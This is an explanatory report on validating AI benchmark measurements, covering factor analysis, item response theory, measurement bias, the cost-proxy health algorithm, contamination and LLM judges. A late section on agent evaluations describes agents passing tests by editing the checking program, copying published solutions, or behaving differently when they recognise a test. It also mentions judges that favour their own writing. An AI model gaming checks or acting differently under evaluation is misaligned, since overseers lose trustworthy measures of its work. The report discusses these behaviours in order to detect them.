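χ² (chi-squared) is the total misfit, here 250.42. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of variances and covariances to be explained minus the number of parameters estimated, here 44. N is the number of models, 591. The result is √(206.42/25,960) = 0.089. This is slightly above Ilić and Gignac's own limit of 0.08, but they accepted the model because the SRMR was only 0.025. Since they revised the model after seeing how earlier versions failed, it needs a fresh set of data before it counts as confirmed.

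Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which summarises scores with a few weighted sums that keep as much of their variation as possible. It resembles factor analysis but has no error term, so, as Kearns points out, variation caused by a quirk of one benchmark, such as an awkward answer format, becomes part of the components. The method still worked well for its purpose of forecasting performance on complex tasks, and its forecasts were more accurate than those based on training compute or model size.

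*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a dominant factor in more recent data. The factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

### Is the general factor just model size?

The three benchmarks at the start of this section correlated at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Suppose no shared ability explains these correlations, but the scores correlate with model size at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and are otherwise unrelated. (Size here is the logarithm of the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.) The correlations between the benchmarks would be the same. An analyst who didn't know the models' sizes would find one factor with a perfect fit and might name it "reasoning".

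An analyst who knows the sizes can subtract the part of each score that size predicts and correlate what is left. In this example, no correlation would remain. Kearns tried this with 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but most of it remains.

In an ordinary five-factor analysis of the same scores, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. Model size, measured by the number of parameters, accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that general factors like the one Ilić and Gignac found are best explained as proxies for size. The figures support a weaker conclusion, since more than half of the variation in the factor is unrelated to the number of parameters. Some of the rest may reflect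 other aspects of scale, such as the amount of training data, which can differ greatly between models of the same size.

The general factor could correlate strongly with model size for two reasons. Size may increase general ability, which then raises scores on many tests, or it may raise each score by a separate route, which would make it a confounder. The correlations alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so a strong link with size would not show that general ability is an illusion.

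Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, puts size, ability and measurement error in separate places:

ability = w × log(size) + the model's own deviation

score = loading × ability + the benchmark's error

A small model with excellent training data has a positive deviation in the first equation. A model that loses marks because of one subtask's odd format has a negative error in the second equation. When there are several abilities, each has its own w, so size can matter more for some than for others.

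Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the flattening near the top. Leaving out some constants, the transformation is

log[(score − chance) / (1 − score)]

For a question with five options, chance is 0.2. A score of 60% becomes log(0.4/0.4) = 0, 90% becomes 1.95, and 95% becomes 2.71. Moving from 90% to 95% therefore counts as much as moving from 60% to about 75%.

The results were mixed:

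| Model of the transformed scores | CFI | RMSEA | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factors | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 |
| Factors that depend on size | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 |

The AIC favours the model that includes size, and the other two indices favour the one that leaves it out, probably because the two kinds of index measure different things. Knowing an AI model's size helps to predict its scores, which lowers the AIC. But the structured model also has to account for the correlation between size and each of the 19 subtasks through only five abilities. It does this imperfectly, probably because size affects some subtasks in ways that the five abilities don't capture.

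In the structured model, three sizeable factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning (as in detecting sarcasm), and keeping track of many steps. But ordinary factors gave nearly the same split on the transformed scores (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

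Kearns then tested the structured model's predictions on each of the 19 subtasks in turn. Each test estimated the evaluated models' abilities from the other 18 subtasks, then used the results of the weakest 80% of models on the remaining subtask to predict those of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a method based on that of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The structured model beat the Ruan-based method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap between the two methods' average errors came from a single subtask, on the order of events in time.

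The comparison with size alone is more informative. Both of the other methods did better than size alone on all 19 subtasks, so a model's scores on other tests carry a good deal of information that its parameter count does not. The common factors are therefore unlikely to reflect only size.

### Looking inside a benchmark

Factor analysis of total scores can't reveal that half the questions in a benchmark measure one thing and half another. *Multidimensional item response theory* works on individual questions instead. It extends the earlier item response model by giving each system several abilities. With two, the usual form is

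P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

θ₁ and θ₂ are the system's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the question depends on each, and d is how easy the question is. If θ₁ is safety and θ₂ is reasoning, a question with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0 separates safe systems from unsafe ones, and skill at reasoning makes no difference to it.

Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. When a₁ and a₂ are both 1 and d is 0, a system with abilities of 2 and 0 has an 88% chance of success, and so does a system with 1 and 1. Such compensation may be unrealistic for questions that need both abilities at once.

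The largest recent application is *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026. It uses the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. Ai2 did not give the program these labels, but it recovered two main dimensions that matched the two groups. Most benchmarks fell where their labels suggest, but BBQ again grouped with the reasoning benchmarks, and three others were more complicated.

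WildJailbreak contains harmful prompts, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. Results on the harmful prompts followed the safety dimension more closely, while those on the harmless prompts followed reasoning. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and answers 60% of the harmless ones has the same average score as a model that refuses 60% and answers 95%, but the two would behave very differently.

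WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ai2 counted refusing or failing to answer as the desired result. Scores depended more on reasoning than on safety, and models that reasoned better scored lower. A model can therefore look safe on WMDP because it knows very little. That may be reassuring about what the model can do, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse to share dangerous knowledge if it had it.

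HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Scores on its standard questions, such as a request for a phishing email, correlated with the safety dimension, as did scores on questions that supply extra context. Scores on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, correlated with it much less. A developer could raise a model's HarmBench score by training it to stop reproducing lyrics, without making it any less likely to write phishing emails.

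The two dimensions reappeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. This shows that the calculation is stable, but every run used the same benchmarks, and the choice of benchmarks strongly influences which factors an analyst can find. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the results of any factor analysis depend on its tasks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose eight benchmarks included no general reasoning tests, needed two or three factors for safety alone.

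Correlations can reveal a badly constructed average even if researchers don't agree on the number of factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Because two of the three benchmarks reward refusal, a developer could raise the average of their scores by making a model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

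### Different factors from the same data

Suppose four tests have loadings on two uncorrelated factors. The table shows two sets of loadings for the same tests.

| Test | General ability | Mathematics versus language | Mathematical ability | Verbal ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Geometry | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Vocabulary | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
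| Reading | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

With the first pair of factors, algebra and geometry should correlate at 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65, and algebra and vocabulary at 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.33. The second pair gives the same figures, apart from rounding. One analyst could therefore report a strong general ability and a smaller difference between mathematical and verbal systems, while another could report two separate abilities and no general one. Both pairs predict the same correlations, so no fit index can show which is correct.

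Moving from one pair to the other is called *rotation*. Analysts usually pick a rotation in which each test has one large loading and the rest are close to zero, because such factors are easy to name. Rotation also changes how much each factor explains. The general factor in the table accounts for 49% of the total variation and the second factor for 16%, but after rotation each accounts for about 33%. A claim that one factor "explains 72%" therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices. The direction of a factor is also arbitrary. In one of Ai2's charts, a lower value on the safety dimension means a safer model.

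Quite different theories can also explain the same correlations. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can all correlate without any general ability, if each test draws on many small skills and shares some of them with the others. If there were 1,000 unrelated, equally important skills and each test drew on a random 730 of them, two tests would share about 533 skills and correlate at about 533/730 = 0.73. This is the average correlation Ilić and Gignac found among their 12 tests.

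The sample of models is another problem. Psychologists can try to draw people at random from a population, but nobody has defined a population of AI models. Kearns notes that developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the available models change quickly. Many models are also near copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing those with similar names and the same number of parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected 192 models, 36 of them from Alibaba.

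Clusters of models can create a general factor even when the tests are unrelated within each cluster. Suppose half the models in a sample score three standard deviations higher than the other half on every test. Any two tests will then correlate at about 0.69 across the sample, even if they are unrelated within each half. The scores on Ilić and Gignac's two history tests seem to form two clusters, judging by the shape of the distributions, so part of the general factor they found may reflect the gap between weak and strong models. Repeating the analysis within each cluster would show how much of the factor comes from that gap.

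Small samples are a particular problem when analysts work with individual questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers than the human exams for which the standard software was designed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their models into two halves. They used one half to pick the 25 AdvBench questions that best separated strong from weak models, but in the other half those questions kept only 28% of their estimated power to separate models. Adding a prior that discouraged extreme estimates raised this to 68%. A two-dimensional analysis of 34,000 questions estimates some 100,000 question parameters from 100 models, so its results are more trustworthy for whole groups of questions than for any single question.

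Finally, the analyst has to name the factors, and the statistics don't determine the names. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and describe these names as summaries, not necessarily validated constructs. Their caution is justified because the factors also match how the benchmarks are scored. The four "refusal strictness" benchmarks all use a language model as the judge, and the two "truthfulness" benchmarks use smaller specialised models. The two "contextual harm" benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones scored by searching the answers for set phrases. AdvBench also fits that name poorly, because it consists largely of blunt harmful requests with little context.

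Both explanations fit the correlations, so deciding between them requires an experiment. Borsboom and colleagues' causal account of validity would also require one, because on that account validity depends on whether differences in the attribute produce differences in the scores. An evaluator could have one LLM judge grade the existing answers to AdvBench and HarmBench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, and then repeat the factor analysis. If AdvBench then loaded on HarmBench's factor, the "contextual harm" factor would have been largely a product of the scoring method.

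## How can evaluators tell whether a measure is biased?

People often call a test biased when one group scores lower on it than another. In measurement, the word has a narrower meaning. A measure is *biased* if systems or people that are equal on the concept can expect different scores because they belong to different groups. An unbiased measure satisfies

E[X | η, G] = E[X | η]

where X is the score, η is the concept, G is the group and E stands for the expected value. Once we know η, learning the group should not change the score we expect. The groups might be patients of different races, models from different developers, or models tested in English and in Swahili.

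Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, are a physical example of a biased measure. According to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, their accuracy varies with the patient's skin, which has led to systematic racial bias in the readings.

A gap between group averages can combine bias with a real difference, just as a gap between two systems' scores can. If one group averages 14 points more than the other, 10 of those points might be real and 4 might be bias, or all 14 might be real. Equal averages don't prove that a test is fair either, because a 10-point bias can hide a real 10-point difference. To separate bias from real differences, an evaluator has to compare members of each group who are equal on the concept the test is meant to measure.

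### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

In an earlier example, American health systems used predicted costs to choose patients for programmes of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product for doing this, which Government Technology identifies as Optum's Impact Pro. Health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

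The software used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses and medicines, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors decided whether those between the 55th and 97th qualified. Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured.

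The software looked fair when judged by how well it predicted costs. At the median risk score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of risk scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. When the researchers compared health instead, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions depends partly on who gets diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

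The choice of proxy explains the difference. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and lower trust in doctors.

The $1,801 figure comes from holding need constant and comparing cost, as the formal definition requires. The comparison of 4.8 conditions with 3.8 holds the score constant and compares need. This second comparison is more practical for a hospital that selects patients by score, but random error can produce a gap in it even when the measure is unbiased. For example, if an unbiased test has a reliability of 0.8 and two groups have true averages of 60 and 50, the best estimate of a person's true level is 0.8 × their score + 0.2 × their group's average. If one person from each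 group scores 55, the estimates of their true levels are 56 and 54.

Black patients in the study were sicker on average than White patients (1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2), so part of the gap in health at equal scores could have arisen this way. But random error in the health measure would have made Black patients' care appear to cost more than White patients' at the same level of measured health, and it cost less.

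The researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only what each one predicted, to see how much the proxy mattered. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
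| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The study's better-known figure is from a simulation, in which the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. It used patients' health in the year being predicted, which a hospital can't know in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a change of proxy would achieve.

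Human review did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of the risk score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried predicting a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

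### What followed

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) found that a hospital with only cost data to train on might do better by giving the model less information. They trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released and that resemble the real ones. One model had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients.

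An extra input can make a model better at predicting a proxy but worse at predicting the concept. Suppose that two people have the same arrest record, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests would therefore rank the two in the wrong order for crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, leaving out an input improves predictions of the concept if the input correlates with the proxy and the concept in opposite directions when the other inputs are held fixed. Evaluators can seldom observe the correlation with the concept, so the researchers suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group where possible. Similarly, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating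 Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the less biased outcome from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

American regulators have since made rules for such tools, but the rules focus on inputs. Federal regulations published by eCFR forbid health providers to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would fall under this requirement because it used age and sex. But its racial bias came from what it predicted, so a review of its inputs could easily have missed the problem.

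Providers had to comply by May 2025, though the American College of Radiology said the government's enforcement plans were unclear. In 2026 the health department issued a final rule on Title VI, the civil-rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that the rule removes disparate impact as a way of determining discrimination. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another without mentioning the group, as happened when cost was used to measure need.

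### Finding the questions that favour one group

When a test has many questions, bias may affect only some of them. A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if it is harder for members of one group than for equally able members of another. To compare test-takers of equal ability, evaluators usually match them by their scores on the whole test or on the other questions.

Suppose that an evaluator has results for 80 older and 80 newer language models. The newer ones are better overall, so the evaluator divides the models into two bands by their scores on the other questions. Here are the results for one suspect question:

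| Band | Newer, right | Newer, wrong | Older, right | Older, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 14 | 6 | 24 | 36 |
| High scorers | 56 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Each row is a two-by-two table of group against result. In the low band, the newer models' odds of being right are 14/6 and the older models' odds are 24/36, so the odds ratio is (14 × 36)/(6 × 24) = 3.5. In the high band, it is (56 × 4)/(4 × 16), also 3.5.

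The *Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio* combines the bands:

α = Σ(ad/N) / Σ(bc/N)

In each band, a and b are the numbers of newer models that were right and wrong, c and d are the same for older models, and N is the total. (This α has nothing to do with Cronbach's alpha.) Both bands contain 80 models, so

α = (504/80 + 224/80) / (144/80 + 64/80) = 9.1/2.6 = 3.5

A value of 1 would mean no DIF. Test publishers often convert the ratio to another scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which here gives −2.9. They usually treat values above 1.5 or below −1.5 as large if they are also statistically significant.

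Matching matters because the newer models are better overall. Without the bands, the odds ratio would be (70 × 40)/(10 × 40) = 7, twice the matched value. Suppose instead that a question is fair, so that in both groups 40% of low scorers and 80% of high scorers answer it correctly. The newer models would still get it right 70% of the time and the older ones 50%, because more of the newer models are in the high band. The matched odds ratio would be exactly 1.

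The calculation does not show why the question favours newer models. The question may have been in their training data, which would be a reason to remove it. Or it may be about a recent scientific discovery that a test of current knowledge ought to cover. School examiners face the same problem. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used language models to analyse 42,180 questions from American state tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose.

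The Mantel-Haenszel ratio can also miss a question that favours one group among weak systems and the other among strong ones, because the two effects cancel. Looking at each band separately would reveal this.

### When are scores comparable across groups?

*Measurement invariance* is the requirement that a whole measurement model work in the same way for every group. For one question or test, the model in group g is

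x = τ_g + λ_g η + e

The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected score when η is zero. Analysts distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one above.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What it allows evaluators to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions depend on which factors | The general structure of the concept |
| Metric | The loadings, λ | How strongly the concept relates to other things |
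| Scalar | The intercepts, τ | Group averages |
| Strict | The variance of the errors, e | Individual scores, with equal precision |

If one group of models follows x = 50 + 10η and another follows x = 45 + 10η, the loadings are equal but the intercepts are not. A one-unit increase in η adds ten points in either group, so evaluators can compare progress between the groups, but not average scores, because systems with the same η score five points apart. If the second equation were x = 50 + 5η, the loadings would differ and metric invariance would fail too. Two systems with η = 0 would both score 50, while two systems with η = 2 would score 70 and 60.

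Strict invariance can fail even when the averages are right. Jacobs and Wallach describe how the UK's Universal Credit system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. Such errors might largely cancel out over a year, but the monthly figures, which the system used to set benefits, would be less precise for people whose paydays move than for people whose paydays are fixed.

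To test for invariance, an analyst fits the factor model to all the groups at once, first with few restrictions, then requiring equal loadings, equal intercepts and equal error variances, adding one requirement at a time. If a step makes the fit much worse, that level of invariance fails. By a common rule of thumb, a fall of up to 0.01 in the comparative fit index (CFI) is acceptable. When only a few questions have intercepts that differ between groups, the analyst can let those intercepts vary and use the remaining questions to compare the groups. This is called partial invariance.

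### Translated benchmarks

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for DIF in translations. They tested 102 models on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and 103 models on seven language versions of Global MMLU, a knowledge test. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

A model may be worse at everything in Telugu than in English, so the researchers could not assume equal ability in both languages. They chose as *anchor items* the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They used these anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, then tested the remaining questions one at a time.

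On average, 48% of the questions tested on MGSM and 32% on Global MMLU were significantly easier or harder than in English, after allowing for the overall difference between the languages. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%. The average shift on MGSM was 1.14 on the item response scale, or an odds ratio of about 3. Among the questions with significant DIF on either benchmark, a typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points.

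The questions also differed in how well they separated strong models from weak ones. In item response models, this property is called *discrimination* and plays the same role as a loading. Across pairs of languages, the questions' difficulty rankings correlated at about 0.5 on average, but their discrimination rankings correlated at only about 0.1. Dhar and colleagues did not formally test metric invariance, but the weak correlation in discrimination makes invariance doubtful. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because within each language, estimates from one half of the models agreed well with estimates from the other half.

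Whether a lower score in Swahili counts as bias depends on the concept being measured. Trouble with Swahili biases the score if an evaluator only wants to know how well a model reasons, but it is relevant to a school in Tanzania that needs a mathematics tutor who can work in Swahili. A mistranslated question is a fault in either case, and Dhar and colleagues recommend checking individual questions so that benchmark creators can retranslate or remove the bad ones.

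### Answering habits and human questionnaires

Models can also differ in their answering habits. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Questions that the same models tended to get right often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". On BIG-Bench Hard and three other benchmarks, this pattern was stronger when scoring used option labels, such as A or B, than when it used the option text.

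Suppose two equally able models are unsure about the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 600 of which have the answer "Yes". If one model says "Yes" whenever it is unsure and the other says "No", the first gets 600 right and the second gets 400. An evaluator can prevent this gap by including equal numbers of questions with each answer, or detect the habit by comparing each model's accuracy on the two kinds of question.

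Psychological tests designed for people raise a more basic problem when given to language models, which may not share the structure that the test assumes. Tom Sühr and colleagues gave language models personality questionnaires in 2023. The models often agreed with opposite statements, for example that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. When the researchers prompted the models to play different personalities, the answers did not separate into the five factors found in people. Configural invariance therefore failed, so a model's "extraversion" score can't be interpreted like a person's.

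The usual scoring can hide this failure. Suppose a model answers 5 on a five-point scale to both "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved." The scoring reverses the second answer to 1 and averages the two to get 3, which looks like a moderately outgoing personality. Comparing the answers to opposite statements would reveal the contradiction. In a later paper (2025), Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI.

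### Contamination

Contamination biases a comparison when some models have seen more of the test questions than others. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2025) reports signs of contamination in many benchmark questions. The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind. When researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in 2024, accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points for some models, while many leading models showed little sign of a drop.

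As with the rewritten GPQA-Diamond questions, a model that could not have seen the originals shows how much of a fall comes from harder questions. The evaluator subtracts its fall from the suspect model's:

| | Old questions | Fresh questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Model trained before the test came out | 62% | 57% | 5 points |

The estimated effect of contamination is 15 − 5 = 10 points. With 200 old and 200 fresh questions, the standard error would be about 6 points if the two models' results were unrelated, so a 10-point effect could be due to chance. The estimate would be more precise if the models tended to fail the same questions. The subtraction is also valid only if harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true if one model scores near the top of the scale.

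Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. An evaluator can change the numbers, names or order of the options and see whether the score falls, as it did for the models that Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately contaminated. But if developers trained a model on reworded versions of the test, another rewording may not reveal the problem. Questions written after the model's training ended are safer, as long as the evaluator keeps them private until the test is over.

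### LLM judges and simulated users

To check an LLM judge, evaluators usually compare its verdicts with human ratings. Simple agreement can be misleading when most answers are good. Suppose that a judge and a person each accept 90% of answers. They would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree 86% of the time, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is

κ = (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.22

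where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may be different in the field as a whole. For scores that decide whether a system is deployed, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha.

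A judge that usually agrees with people can still be biased if most of its mistakes favour the same system. One example is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good, and that models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. To test for this, an evaluator can take answers that people rated as equally good and compare the judge's marks for its own answers with its marks for other models' answers. For example, a judge that passes 30% of its own bad answers but only 10% of other models' bad answers is biased.

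Evaluators can correct for a judge's errors without having people grade everything. They have people grade a random sample of each system's answers, calculate how far the judge was off, and adjust the full result. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Here is an invented example:

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on all 2,000 answers | 84% | 76% |
| Judge's pass rate on the 200 answers that people checked | 83% | 77% |
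| People's pass rate on the same 200 | 73% | 78% |
| Correction | −10 points | +1 point |
| Corrected pass rate | 74% | 77% |

The correction turns an 8-point lead for P into a 3-point lead for Q. If the judge disagreed with people on 14% of P's checked answers and 9% of Q's, the standard error of the corrected gap is about 3.5 points. The evaluator therefore can't tell which system is better, but the judge's 8-point lead for P was probably wrong. Using one average correction for both systems would have left P ahead, because the judge was lenient only to P. If the human graders are biased, for instance towards long answers, the correction will reproduce their bias.

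Some tests of agents also use a language model to play the customer. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from τ-bench. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than for speakers of Standard American English. An agent's score may therefore be a less accurate measure of how well it will serve AAVE speakers, even if every judge agrees.

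### Agents that score without doing the task

An agent can pass a test without doing what the test is supposed to measure. Caban cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and an agent that does nothing passes 38 of them. Two other agents both score 50. One passes all 38 of those tasks but only 12 of the other 62, or 19%. The other passes 20 of the 38 and 30 of the 62, or 48%. The second agent is much better at tasks that require action, but the total doesn't show it. Evaluators could reveal the difference with almost no extra work by running a do-nothing agent first and reporting the two kinds of task separately.

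Other shortcuts show up only in the transcript, the record of what an agent did. An agent might find a published solution online or edit the program that checks its work. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes a write-up by the agency's AI centre on how models can cheat on agent evaluations, with lessons from using AI tools to search transcripts. Reviewers should read successful runs as well as failures, because the results table doesn't distinguish runs that succeeded by cheating from other successes.

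Reading a few transcripts gives limited reassurance. If a reviewer reads 60 randomly chosen successes and finds no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as about 5% (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number read). AI tools can search every transcript, but they are LLM judges too, so evaluators need to check a sample of the tools' verdicts by hand.

When only some agents find a shortcut, it is fairer to remove the runs that used it and close the loophole than to subtract the same number of points from every agent. Agents that recognise a test and change their behaviour in response are harder to catch, since their transcripts may contain no cheating.

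### Matching needs an unbiased measure

Most of these checks compare systems or people that are equal on the concept. Evaluators can't observe the concept, so they match on a score, and that score may have the bias they are looking for.

System B, from the beginning of this report, had seen 100 of the 300 questions on a mathematics test. It gets all of those right and 70% of the other 200, for a total of 80%. If a large group of models like B were matched by total score with uncontaminated models that get 80% of both sets right, B's group would do 20 points better on the questions they had seen and 10 points worse on the rest. A DIF analysis would report that 100 questions favour B's group and 200 favour the other group, although nothing is wrong with the 200.

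The two effects cancel (100 × 20 = 200 × 10) because the matching makes the totals equal. DIF analysis can therefore show that some questions behave differently from others, but not that the test as a whole is biased. If the models had seen all 300 questions, every question would favour them equally and the analysis would flag none of them.

One partial remedy is *purification*. The analyst removes the questions with the most DIF from the matching score, matches the groups again on the rest, and repeats the process until the results stop changing. In this example, that would probably remove the 100 contaminated questions. If the models had seen 200 questions instead, their total would be 90%. Compared with clean models that also scored 90%, they would score 10 points higher on the 200 questions they had seen and 20 points lower on the 100 they had not. Purification would then tend to remove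 the clean questions, which show the larger gap, and keep the contaminated ones.

Anchor items avoid this if evaluators have independent reasons to trust them, as they might for questions written after the models' training ended. Anchors chosen because they look stable in the same data, as in the study of translations, are weaker evidence. If translation into Swahili made every question equally harder, the anchors would become harder too, and evaluators would mistake the whole change for lower ability in Swahili.

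Evaluators can also match on a measure with different faults. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests and blood pressure, which don't depend on what an insurer paid. Those records have gaps, since patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer tests, but they were enough to expose the problem with using cost as a proxy.

With AI systems, evaluators can often run an experiment instead of matching. They can give a judge the same answer under two authors' names, or train two copies of a small model, one with the test questions and one without. The answers or models then differ only in what the evaluator changed. Experiments can't change a patient's race or reveal unreported crimes. In such cases, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under a range of assumptions about what cannot be observed. When they did this with arrest data, leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions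 of crime if they assumed that people in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record. It made predictions worse if they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

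## Do scores predict performance outside the test, and is prediction enough?

A firm that buys a coding system wants working software, so a benchmark score is useful to it only if higher-scoring systems write better software. A score has *criterion validity* if it tracks or predicts an outcome, such as software quality, that is observed separately from the test. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish predictive validity, where the score predicts a later outcome, from concurrent validity, where it agrees with an already validated assessment under the same conditions.

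A prediction also needs *external validity*, meaning it holds under conditions other than the test's. Scores that predict how many bugs a system will fix in tidy, well-documented code may not predict how many it will fix in old code with no documentation.

### How to test a prediction

The evaluator first chooses an outcome that users care about and that people can record without knowing the scores. The outcome also has to be fairly reliable, because no score can correlate strongly with something that is mostly chance.

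The next step is to fix the prediction in advance, including the result that would count as failure. *SHELF* (2026) did this when testing whether a synthetic benchmark for library-catalogue tasks ranks models in the same order as two collections of natural data. The subject task had four versions: classification, retrieval, clustering and pairs. Before the last three were run, *SHELF* set a rule for success. A comparison would pass if the rank correlation was at least 0.6 and the lower end of its interval was above zero, and at least three of the four versions had to pass against both collections. With 24 models, all eight comparisons passed, and they still passed without the three weakest models. The classification results were already known when the rule was written, so only six of the eight were real predictions.

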